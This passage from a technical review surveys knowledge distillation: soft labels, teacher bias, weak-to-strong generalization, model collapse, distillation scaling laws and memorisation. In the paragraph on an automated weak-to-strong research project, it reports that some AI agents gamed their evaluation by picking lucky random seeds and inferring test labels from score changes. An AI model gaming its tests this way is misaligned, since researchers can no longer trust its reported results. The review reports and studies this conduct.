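Both rows have the same inputs, teacher outputs and student, yet distillation does harm in the first and good in the second. Only reference labels can distinguish the two cases, and it may not take many. Li and Cai show that the number of labels needed to decide how much weight to give each of several teachers depends on the number of teachers, not on the size of the student's representation.

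*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a similar division for linear regression with many features. More unlabelled inputs can bring the error from fitting the teacher's labels down to zero, and the student can filter out some of the teacher's noise. But whatever the teacher was structurally unable to represent limits how well the student can do, and the student may have to discard useful information to match the teacher.

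### Soft labels, variance and bias

Soft labels can remove the randomness of hard labels without needing several labels for each kind of input. Many inputs have no single right answer. Suppose 70% of the people who write a certain squiggle mean a 3 and 30% mean an 8. A hard label taken from one writer will be 3 or 8 depending on the writer, while a perfect soft label gives 3 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3.

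If an image is a 3 with probability 0.7 and an 8 with probability 0.3, a student that predicts those probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.36 when the hard label is 3 and 1.20 when it is 8, for a weighted average of 0.61. With the soft label, its cross-entropy is 0.61 every time. *A statistical perspective on distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that replacing sampled labels with the true class probabilities leaves the average loss unchanged and can lower its variance. Lower variance gives a student with limited data a more reliable target.

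Real teachers only approximate the true probabilities. The preprint version, *Why distillation helps* (2020), gives a bound on how far the training loss can stray from the loss on the whole population:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{training loss} - \text{true loss})^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{V}{N} + C\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|t - p^*\|\big)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of training inputs, $V$ is the variance of the loss across inputs, $t$ is the teacher's probabilities, $p^*$ is the true probabilities, and $C$ is a constant. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, but the second doesn't depend on $N$. If the teacher gives every such squiggle a 0.9 probability of being a 3, the student will learn 0.9 even from a million of them.

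The second term combines two kinds of teacher error. One is bias, the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of many versions of the teacher, each trained on new data. The other is the variation between those versions. For a student with only one teacher, both are fixed, so adding unlabelled inputs does not remove them.

This is why the most accurate teacher may not be the best one. Two teachers that give the 3 probabilities of 0.72 and 0.99 choose the same answer, so accuracy can't distinguish them, but 0.99 is much further from the true probability. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers of 8 to 56 layers on photographs in 100 categories and distilled each into a student of 8 layers. The teachers' accuracy kept rising with depth, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse and so did the students' accuracy.

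Depth changes many things at once, so that experiment doesn't isolate the cause. A second experiment, on artificial data with known class probabilities, comes closer. The researchers distorted the teacher's probabilities without changing its top answers, and the benefit of distillation shrank as the distortion grew. They expect the bound to be loose, and it assumes that the teacher and student learn from separate data. In practice, the bound implies that distillation helps when the teacher's bias causes less error than the student would make by learning from a small set of true labels.

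### The same solution, reached sooner

Lower variance also speeds up training. The gradient on the logit for 3 is the student's probability for 3 minus the label's. If the student already gives the squiggle the correct probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, a hard label makes this gradient −0.3 when the label is 3 and +0.7 when it isn't. These gradients average to zero, but each example still pushes the student away from the correct probabilities. With a perfect soft label, the gradient is zero every time.

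Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, prove that exact class probabilities remove this noise for any student able to represent them. As the teacher's estimates get noisier, training converges less well, until soft labels are no better than hard ones. They therefore recommend Bayesian teachers, which average over many plausible parameter settings and tend to give better probabilities. In their experiments, these teachers raised student accuracy by up to 4.27% and reduced training noise by up to 30%.

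Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that speed is the main benefit of distillation. Their first model is a family that includes linear and logistic regression, in which the teacher uses all the available features and the student uses only some. They prove that the student approaches the same solution whether it trains on true labels or on the teacher's predictions. Its estimates scatter less around that solution when it trains on the teacher's predictions, and this advantage grows with the variability of the true labels.

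A house-price example shows why the solution is the same. The teacher predicts prices from size and location, and the student uses size alone. The part of the price that the best linear teacher leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with size, because otherwise the teacher could have used size to predict better. Removing that part leaves the student's best-fit line unchanged and makes the points less scattered around it.

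The argument relies on the assumption, made in Xie and colleagues' main result, that the teacher has minimised its risk, meaning its expected loss on the true distribution. If the teacher instead overprices every large house by 10%, its error is correlated with size, so the student learns the error, and faster training only makes it do so sooner.

Their second model replaces a large matrix with a much simpler one. The teacher keeps the matrix's main components, and the student keeps only the largest. Again, both kinds of training reach the same solutions, and distillation takes fewer steps if the matrix is large enough, because the teacher has already removed many small components that the student would otherwise have to remove. They also trained small GPT-2 language models on web text, with a medium-sized GPT-2 as the teacher. Distilled students reached a given loss in fewer steps on every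 subset of the text, and the reduction was largest where the next token was hardest to predict. Their theorems cover simple problems, and those for the regression models describe only the late stages of training.

There is less conflict than there seems to be between Menon and colleagues' conclusion that distillation produces better students and Xie and colleagues' conclusion that it only makes them learn faster. In Xie and colleagues' theorem for a fixed dataset, the teacher learned from the same examples as the student, so it has no extra information to pass on. Menon and colleagues' teacher learned from other data, so its probabilities can give new information to a student with few labels. Unlimited true labels would remove that advantage. Neither account gives the student a way to correct a biased teacher.

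### When a student can't fit its teacher's mistakes

Lang and colleagues argue that a student corrects a teacher's systematic mistakes when it can't reproduce them without also getting other inputs wrong. Suppose a teacher labels a review as negative because it contains the word "horrible", although the reviewer loved the film. If the student gives similar labels to paraphrases, copying this mistake means labelling the review's paraphrases as negative too. But the teacher labels many of those paraphrases correctly, so copying the mistake would reduce the student's overall agreement with the teacher.

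Formally, take all the inputs of one true class. Let $G$ be the ones that the teacher labels correctly and $B$ the ones it labels wrongly. Each input has a set of neighbours, such as its fluent paraphrases, and $\mathcal{N}(U)$ is the set of all neighbours of the inputs in $U$. The expansion condition, with constants $c$ and $q$, is that

$$P(\mathcal{N}(U)\,|\,B) > c\,P(U\,|\,G) \quad\text{whenever}\quad P(U\,|\,G) > q$$

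In words, the neighbours of any sizeable share of the correctly labelled inputs must make up at least $c$ times that share of the wrongly labelled inputs. The condition only needs to hold for the sets $U$ that a student could produce, namely the inputs in $G$ that the student labels correctly and in the same way as all their neighbours.

Suppose $c$ is 0.8 and the student meets that description on 90% of $G$. The neighbours of those inputs then include more than 72% of $B$. The student gives these neighbours the same, correct label, so it corrects more than 72% of the teacher's mistakes in that class.

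Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound. If the student is consistent across all neighbours and fits the teacher's labels reasonably well, its error within the class satisfies

$$e_S \;\le\; d + e_T\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

When $c$ is 0, this is the upper half of the elementary bound. When $c$ is above two-thirds, the term for the teacher's error lowers the bound on the student's error. The full theorem adds a penalty for inputs on which the student is inconsistent. Another version requires only that the student agree with most neighbours, but it needs a stronger form of expansion.

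They tested the theory on film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative in the opposite case, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier using the numerical representations of a pretrained language model. The student figures are the worst of five training runs:

| True class | Measured $c$ | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
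|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The bounds, which come from a slightly tighter version of the formula, correctly separated the class in which the student improved on its teacher from the one in which it did not. The student also did much better than chance on reviews that the teacher had left unlabelled, with errors of 16% and 29%. The choice of student matters because a classifier that only counts words could give all its weight to "incredible" and "horrible" and so copy the teacher's rule without correcting any of its errors.

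To check the condition on real data, Lang and colleagues proceeded in four steps:

1. Use true labels to sort the teacher's outputs into right and wrong.
2. For each wrongly labelled review, generate a paraphrase that the teacher labels correctly.
3. Train a student on a random sample and find the correctly labelled reviews that it also gets right. Divide the share of paraphrases from step 2 that fall in this group by the group's share of all correctly labelled reviews.
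4. Repeat with other samples and keep the smallest ratio as the estimate of $c$.

The check needs reference labels, so it can't replace an audit of the teacher. Finding the true minimum over all possible students is computationally intractable, so the estimate of $c$ may be too high. The test also used a teacher whose mistakes were easy to correct, because each depended on one word and rewording the review was enough to undo it. A language model that mislabels sarcastic reviews would probably mislabel their paraphrases too. Its mistakes would have few correctly labelled neighbours, and the theory would give no reason to expect the student to correct them. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student's training when the inputs are unfamiliar to the teacher.

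### Advantages the student brings with it

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) identifies three ways a student can outperform its teacher, each starting from something the teacher lacked.

The simplest way for a student to do better than its teacher is to fit the data more cautiously. Ridge regression fits a line while penalising large coefficients, which stops the model from fitting noise. In Moniri and Hassani's setting, the teacher's best penalty equals the noise variance times the number of features divided by the number of labelled examples. With 500 features, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, it is 0.25. A teacher with a smaller penalty has fitted some noise, and a student with its own penalty can remove part of it. If the teacher's penalty is already 0.25 or more, a student trained by plain ridge regression never does better than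 the teacher.

A student can get past that limit if it applies its penalty more selectively. Moniri and Hassani model pretraining as knowledge of a direction correlated with the right answer, and the student penalises coefficients less along that direction. When the correlation is strong enough, the student can beat even a teacher with the best possible penalty.

Their third mechanism combines skills. Their example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes vocabulary and grammar as well as reasoning. The teacher learns the language but not the reasoning, which is harder to pick up from the task's data. The student already has the reasoning from pretraining and learns the language from the teacher. In their mathematical version, a single training step gives the student the easy part without erasing the hard part, though too much training on the teacher's labels could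 erase it.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies how much a student can improve on its teacher in two-layer networks with random first layers. For certain simple targets, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so a tenfold smaller teacher error means a hundredfold smaller student error. An earlier lower bound rules out any faster rate. With other targets or stopping times, the gain can be smaller or absent. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that a student may improve on its teacher even with the same capacity, the same training rule and no penalty. The student's only restriction is a limited number of inputs, which prevents it from copying the teacher exactly.

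Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, note that a student trained only on its teacher's predictions can be substantially worse than the teacher. They propose using a weighted combination of the two models' predictions. For ridge regression, the best combination beats the teacher for almost every choice of penalties. The best weight can be negative or greater than 1, and finding it requires a small set of reference labels because unlabelled data doesn't determine it.

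### When students become teachers

If each student then teaches the next, errors can build up from model to model, in addition to the drift within a single text.

In the simplest example, we draw 100 samples from a normal distribution, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 samples from that one, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. That mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, so each generation's expected variance is $1 - \tfrac{1}{100} = 0.99$ times the previous one. After 50 generations, it is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, of the original.

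The centre also drifts, and after 50 generations it is typically about 0.63 of the original standard deviation from where it started. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 keeps the expected variance constant, but most chains still narrow while a few become very wide.

Random sampling error shifts each generation's fitted distribution. The next generation trains on samples that all come from this shifted distribution, so for that generation the error is systematic, and drawing more samples from the shifted model can't reverse it.

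*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought this problem to wide attention under the name model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the paper found that rare events disappear from the models' output and behaviour narrows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of accumulating error: finite samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. For the normal distribution, the only source of error is finite samples.

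Keeping the real data and adding each generation's samples to it can stop error from growing without limit. Suppose each generation estimates an average using a new batch of samples, and all batches are equal-sized with the same spread. Scale the expected squared error so that it is 1 for the first estimate, which is made from real data. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds its own sampling error to the errors it inherits, so the expected squared error after $n$ generations is $n$. If all batches are kept, the $n$th batch is only $1/n$ of the data and shifts the estimate by $1/n$ of its sampling error. This adds $1/n^2$ to the expected squared error, and the total, $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$, never exceeds 1.65.

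| Data used in generation $n$ | $n=1$ | $n=10$ | $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest model's output only, $n$ batches of it | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 10% fresh real data, 90% latest output | 1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| All batches so far, real and synthetic | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| $n$ batches of real data | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proves that in linear regression, error stays below a fixed limit when each new batch of data is added to the earlier ones. Earlier work had shown that error grows in proportion to the number of generations when each batch replaces the last. If the datasets grow but are entirely synthetic, error rises with the logarithm of the number of generations, which is slower but still has no limit.

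Their experiments mostly agree. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories, had each model write a new dataset of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. Replacing the old data with the new raised the error on held-out stories for every model and temperature tested, while adding the new data to the old left the error equal or lower. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so this tests whether keeping the original data matters, but not whether that data must be written by people. With a model that generates molecular structures, accumulating data kept the error roughly constant over eight generations. With images of faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

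Part of the dispute over these results is about what "collapse" means. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theory, only error that grows without limit is collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term for error well above what the same amount of natural data would give. Accumulation leads to collapse only under the second definition. In the last two rows of the table, it keeps the error down to 1.6 after 100 generations, but the same amount of real data would have cut it to 0.01.

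The second definition also fits a more pessimistic result by Dohmatob and colleagues, which *Context Collapse* calls "strong model collapse". They found that synthetic data making up as little as 0.1% of the training set can stop a model from improving as the dataset grows, even if the model doesn't get worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also cites evidence that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

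Accumulation isn't guaranteed to prevent collapse under the first definition either. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), it still requires regularity conditions on the problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) suggests that long chains may need fresh real data in every generation, and the amount matters. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a chain with 10% fresh data in which the generated distribution spread out instead of narrowing as errors accumulated.

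Verifying synthetic data is another possible remedy, besides adding real data. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) cites work in which sufficiently effective verification reduced collapse. A checker that rejects wrong outputs adds information that the previous model didn't have, much as new real data does. But if the checker shares the model's mistakes, it would let them through to the next generation.

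## Experiments on how much capability the student gains

Only experiments can show how far a student will fall short of its teacher or overtake it. For *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, at temperature 1, and each teacher had trained on a different part of the data. Students were scored by their cross-entropy on real text, not by how closely they matched their teachers.

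### A scaling law for distillation

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's cross-entropy from its size and the amount of data. Busbridge and colleagues first held the teacher fixed and varied the student, then did the reverse. They found that a teacher's size and training length affected the student only through the teacher's own cross-entropy. A small teacher with long training and a large one with short training were equally useful if they predicted text equally well. The fitted law is

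$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the cross-entropies of the student and teacher, $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde L_S$ is the cross-entropy the same student would reach by ordinary training on that many tokens. The remaining symbols are fitted positive constants.

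The term after $L_T$ measures how badly the student copies the teacher. Its last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The two factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder to copy. The large bracket changes the rate of that growth when the teacher's cross-entropy passes $d_1$ times the cross-entropy the student could reach without a teacher. The law matched the measured values to within about 1%, even for models stronger than those used to fit it. However, because the copying term is always positive, the law can't predict a student with lower cross-entropy than its teacher, which some students in the experiments achieved.

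A better teacher lowers the first term and raises the second, and past some point the second rises by more than the first falls. In an example with invented numbers, the large bracket stays close to 1, $c_0$ is 5, and the copying term is 0.30 when the teacher's cross-entropy is 2.5.

| Teacher's cross-entropy | Copying term | Student's cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.12 | 3.12 |
| 2.5 | 0.30 | 2.80 |
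| 2.0 | 0.92 | 2.92 |

The best teacher in the table doesn't produce the best student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues observed it in their runs, where the KL divergence between teacher and student rose with every improvement in the teacher. They argue that the gap is in learning capacity, meaning both what a model can represent and how well training can find it, and that a difference in size is only a special case. A teacher no bigger than its student could in principle become too strong to be its best teacher if it were trained for much longer.

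The best teacher therefore depends on how much training the student gets, as Song and Zheng point out. They also caution that these laws describe pretraining on existing text, which is very different from teaching a finished chatbot to reason. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites related work on pretraining in which small or undertrained teachers improved larger students, while stronger teachers brought no further gain or reversed the gain.

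### When distillation beats ordinary training

Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as running it on that token, and the teacher has to run on every token the student trains on. If running the student on a token takes 1 unit of computation, training it takes about 3, and running a teacher four times its size adds about 4. With the same computation, ordinary training could cover more than twice as many tokens.

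Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training, counting either none of the teacher's compute, only the compute for running it, only the compute for training it, or both. If someone has already trained the teacher, or will use it for many students or other purposes, distillation is the better choice up to a compute threshold that rises with the student's size. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training catches up, because with enough data it produces the best model of that size, while a distilled student is still limited by its teacher. If the available compute has to cover training a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gives the better model.

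### Two conditions for on-policy success

The strongest teacher can also be a poor choice for on-policy distillation, which usually comes after pretraining. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) propose that it succeeds only when the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher has learned something that the student's own training didn't cover.

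For the first condition, they taught a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, which had only been pretrained, with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers of broadly similar ability in mathematics. One teacher was Alibaba's released chat model, and the other was a base model that the researchers had trained further by reinforcement learning. The second teacher produced the better student. That pair also started with a higher overlap ratio, which is the average share of tokens that appear in both models' lists of most likely next tokens. The overlap with the chat model caught up later in training, but the accuracy of the student it taught didn't.

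The evidence for the second condition comes mainly from descendants of two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1. The two distilled models, here called R1-1.5B and R1-7B, have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Student | Teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | R1-7B | No improvement |
| R1-1.5B | R1-7B after reinforcement learning | Large improvement |
| R1-1.5B | R1-1.5B after reinforcement learning | Over 80% of the gap to the teacher closed |
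| R1-1.5B after reinforcement learning | R1-1.5B | Back to its level before reinforcement learning |
| R1-1.5B after reinforcement learning | R1-7B | Back to about the same level |

The last two rows show the reverse-distillation test. As expected, a student trained to match its own earlier version loses what it had gained since. More surprisingly, training the student to match R1-7B, which scored slightly higher than the student, also lowered its score, along almost the same path as training it to match the much weaker earlier version. Benchmarks count final answers, whereas the training matches probabilities token by token, so the two teachers must have given nearly the same probabilities on the student's text.

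The second condition, that the teacher has something new to offer, is the weak point. Li, Zuo and colleagues infer novelty from the teacher's training history and the student's improvement. They don't measure it separately, so the condition is hard to apply before a training run.

### What changes inside the student

The overlap ratio rose from about 72% to 91% in the run that closed over 80% of the gap, and stayed flat in the failed run with R1-7B. Throughout training, the tokens on both lists held 97% to 99% of each model's total probability. Training on those shared tokens alone worked about as well as training on all 16 tokens on the student's list, while training on the unshared ones worked much less well. Since the shared tokens held nearly all the probability from the start, the tokens that joined them later can't have had much, so most of the improvement must have come from shifting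 probability among tokens that were already likely under both models.

That account doesn't explain why R1-7B failed. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that R1-7B gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher average score than a randomly chosen wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. They suspect that R1-7B's corrections at different tokens cancelled each other out, but haven't tested this.

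*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a different explanation. It compares four teachers for the same Qwen3 base model, and the teacher with the highest scores was the least effective. A teacher's effectiveness depended on whether its token scores separated correct student answers from incorrect ones. R1-7B seems to be a counterexample, although the two measures of separation may not be equivalent.

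*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) supports the view that overlap matters. Students learned best from teachers with moderate overlap at the start, since very low overlap makes the signal hard to use and very high overlap leaves little to learn. Growth in overlap strongly predicted the student's gain, but it can only be seen during training, so it is more useful for stopping a bad run early than for avoiding one.

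A poor match can be partly repaired. When Li, Zuo and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on 200,000 answers from the chat model, on-policy training with that teacher went much better and ended higher. The comparison run didn't train on those answers, so part of the benefit may come from the extra training. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) finds that for pairs with low overlap, training on a stored set of student answers often works better than generating fresh ones. It suggests this is because fresh answers grow longer and stranger during training, until the teacher is scoring text unlike anything it would write.

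Measurements of long answers fit that explanation. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut off student answers at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher raised accuracy by 37 percentage points when it took over after 1,000 tokens and by 2 points when it took over after 16,000. Training worked best with answers capped at 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable with caps of 10,000 and 15,000.

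### Two ceilings

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measures how much on-policy distillation can improve small students. The training mostly made students reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. After distillation, a student's accuracy with one attempt per problem never exceeded the share of problems it could already solve at least once in many attempts. That share changed by about 0.1 or less in most runs, but it rose by 0.134 and 0.103 for the two larger students when they had first been fine-tuned on text the teacher had written.

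The teacher's accuracy also limits the student's, and smaller students stay further below it. In a single attempt, one teacher in the study answers directly and gets an average of 59.5% of problems right, while the other writes a reasoning trace first and gets 85.7%. The accuracies below are approximate because they are the reported shares multiplied by these averages.

| Student's parameters | Direct teacher: share of its accuracy reached | Student's accuracy | Reasoning teacher: share reached | Student's accuracy |
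|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 92% | 55% | 76% | 65% |
| 1.7 billion | 74% | 44% | 46% | 39% |
| 0.6 billion | 55% | 33% | 34% | 29% |

The largest student did better with the stronger teacher, but the two smaller students did worse with it. This looks like another example of the capacity gap, though the reasoning teacher's students had also gone through a different round of fine-tuning beforehand and had to write much longer answers.

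### The imitation dispute of 2023

In early 2023, developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by fine-tuning base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online.

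Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but the student scored lower than ChatGPT on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31 and the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20. Training on the conversations lowered the student's score to 15, even as its style became more like ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time and the student 81%. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt matched the first in this way 83% of the time. The workers had judged the answers by their confident, tidy prose and missed the errors. GPT-4 showed the same trend when it graded the answers.

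Gudibande and colleagues also found, despite their paper's title, that imitation could transfer a narrow ability. When they trained a model on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, its score on that benchmark rose from 20 to 27, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. Training on a modest number of general conversations did not transfer all of ChatGPT's abilities, as the base model had seen around a thousand times more text in pretraining than those conversations contained.

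Reasoning distillation has since settled the broad version of the dispute. Students trained on reasoning traces solve competition problems whose answers a program can check, as the OpenThoughts student did on the 2025 AIME, and they could not do this by imitating a confident style alone. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) shows more clearly what transfers. Training on traces from Countdown, a toy arithmetic game, improved strong base models on mathematics, programming and science. It also worked better than training on a varied set of mathematics problems without traces. Countdown doesn't teach science, so the students must have learned ways of working, such as trying an approach and checking it.

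The older concern that students learn little beyond style still applies to weak students. In the same experiments, weaker base models copied the length and wordiness of the traces but gained little that carried over to other subjects. Scores outside mathematics also tended to dip during training before recovering, so a short training run could make a method look as if it taught only style.

### Strong students of weak teachers

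*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 project at OpenAI, reversed the usual arrangement. Its purpose was to imitate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels to get a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

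$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copies its teacher exactly, including its mistakes, has a PGR of 0.

Students almost always beat their teachers, but the size of the gain varies widely by task. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the performance gap (a PGR of about 0.5). On chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero with the weakest teachers and above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the PGR was about 0.1, and this result is the most relevant because the task is the closest to real supervision of AI systems.

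An extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap between teacher and student. When the gap was small, the term had little effect or did slight harm. The researchers also warn that their setting may be too easy. The strong student models had been trained on a great deal of human-level work in pretraining, so the weak teacher's labels only had to bring out knowledge that was already there, which may not be true for abilities beyond the human level.

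The newest results come from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, worked in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000 and reached 0.97.

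Many of the agents' methods rely on the student's existing capability. One that scored 0.78 treats each weak label as an unreliable measurement, uses the student's own predictions to estimate how reliable it is, and retrains the student on the corrected labels. Such methods need a student whose predictions are already useful. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on other tasks. The better one worked on both mathematics and programming, but the other failed on programming, where the student's unaided predictions were much weaker.

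Results elsewhere would probably be lower than the 0.97. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune against the test set, and some cheated by picking lucky random seeds or working out test labels from changes in the score. When the researchers tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of eliciting the model's own judgements was too crude.

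### What happens to the teacher's uncertainty

Two students with the same accuracy can differ in confidence and in how much their answers vary. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* distinguishes variation among one student's answers, which should match the teacher's, from variation between students trained the same way, which should be close to zero.

Small classifiers trained on hard labels for handwritten digits and several other datasets ended up about as uncertain as their teachers. But in a language-model experiment on biomedical questions, with GPT-2 as the teacher and a smaller version of it as the student, students trained on one sampled answer per question gave noticeably less varied answers than the teacher. Small random changes to the student's starting parameters also produced quite different students.

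Cui and Pei, who ran these experiments, attribute the narrowing to the single sample, which shows the student only one of many possible answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because single samples over many similar questions still reflect the teacher's full spread, and a student loses that spread only by memorising the particular answer to each question. In another of their experiments, where all the students trained on the same teacher answers, the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's, so the direction of the distortion seems to depend on the set-up.

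More samples help in any case. With five answers per question and a weighting that favours the less variable model, similarity to the reference answers rose from 0.319 to 0.365. The correlation between the teacher's variability and the student's rose from 0.071 to 0.152, which is still low. These models are old and small, and using five answers also increases the amount of training text, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current systems.

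### How much memorised text the student inherits

Language models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word, including private or copyrighted text. Distillation might filter out such passages, since the student learns from the teacher's outputs. Two studies compared a distilled student with a model of the same size trained on the original data, and came to opposite conclusions.

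Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation models for five language pairs, using 12 to 48 million sentence pairs for each. Students trained on the teacher's translations reproduced the original human translations word for word 3.4% more often than the baseline did. The share of these exact matches that a model could produce from at most three-quarters of the source sentence was 57% higher for students than for the baseline. Students also got stuck repeating phrases 31% more often, though this varied a lot between languages.

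In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same passages using the teacher's soft labels. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the passage's first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

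| Model | Passages memorised |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% |
| Baseline | 0.17% |
| Distilled student | 0.07% |

The student also memorised 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. Two other model families showed the same order.

Both studies find that students memorise less than their teachers, so the studies disagree only about the baseline. The type of label doesn't explain the disagreement, because Borkar and colleagues also trained a student on text the teacher wrote, as in the translation study, and it too memorised 0.07%. This result also weakens their own explanation that soft labels let a student stay unsure where ordinary training would force it to memorise.

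For the student trained on generated text, a more likely reason is how much of the original wording the teacher reproduces. A source sentence has few good translations, and the translation teachers reproduced 18.4% of the human ones exactly. A web passage can continue in many ways, and the language-model teacher reproduced only a third of one percent of the original continuations, so a student trained on its output rarely saw them. The measures also differ, since the 57% figure is a share of exact matches, while the web study counts all passages.

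If that is right, the risk is greatest where the input nearly determines the output, as in translation, and where the student trains on the teacher's text. The web study's results are consistent with the second point. The student trained on generated text inherited 50 of the passages that only the teacher had memorised, 2.7 times as many as the student trained on soft labels. Cleaning the data first can help in both settings. Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages their student had memorised and distilled again, and the new student memorised four. Dankers and Raunak briefly fine-tuned the teacher on 500,000 of its most reliable examples before it translated anything, which cut the students' repeated phrases by 59% and left translation quality about the same.

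## Experiments on which mistakes the student copies

A student's accuracy doesn't show which mistakes it learned from its teacher. According to *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), when a teacher misses part of the true pattern, a student can keep getting closer to the teacher while the student's error on the task stops falling, because the student learns to miss that part too. Detecting copied mistakes requires comparing the student with the teacher on each input. It also requires comparing them with a model that never learned from the teacher, since any two models trained for the same task share many mistakes.

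### Natural mistakes and two controls

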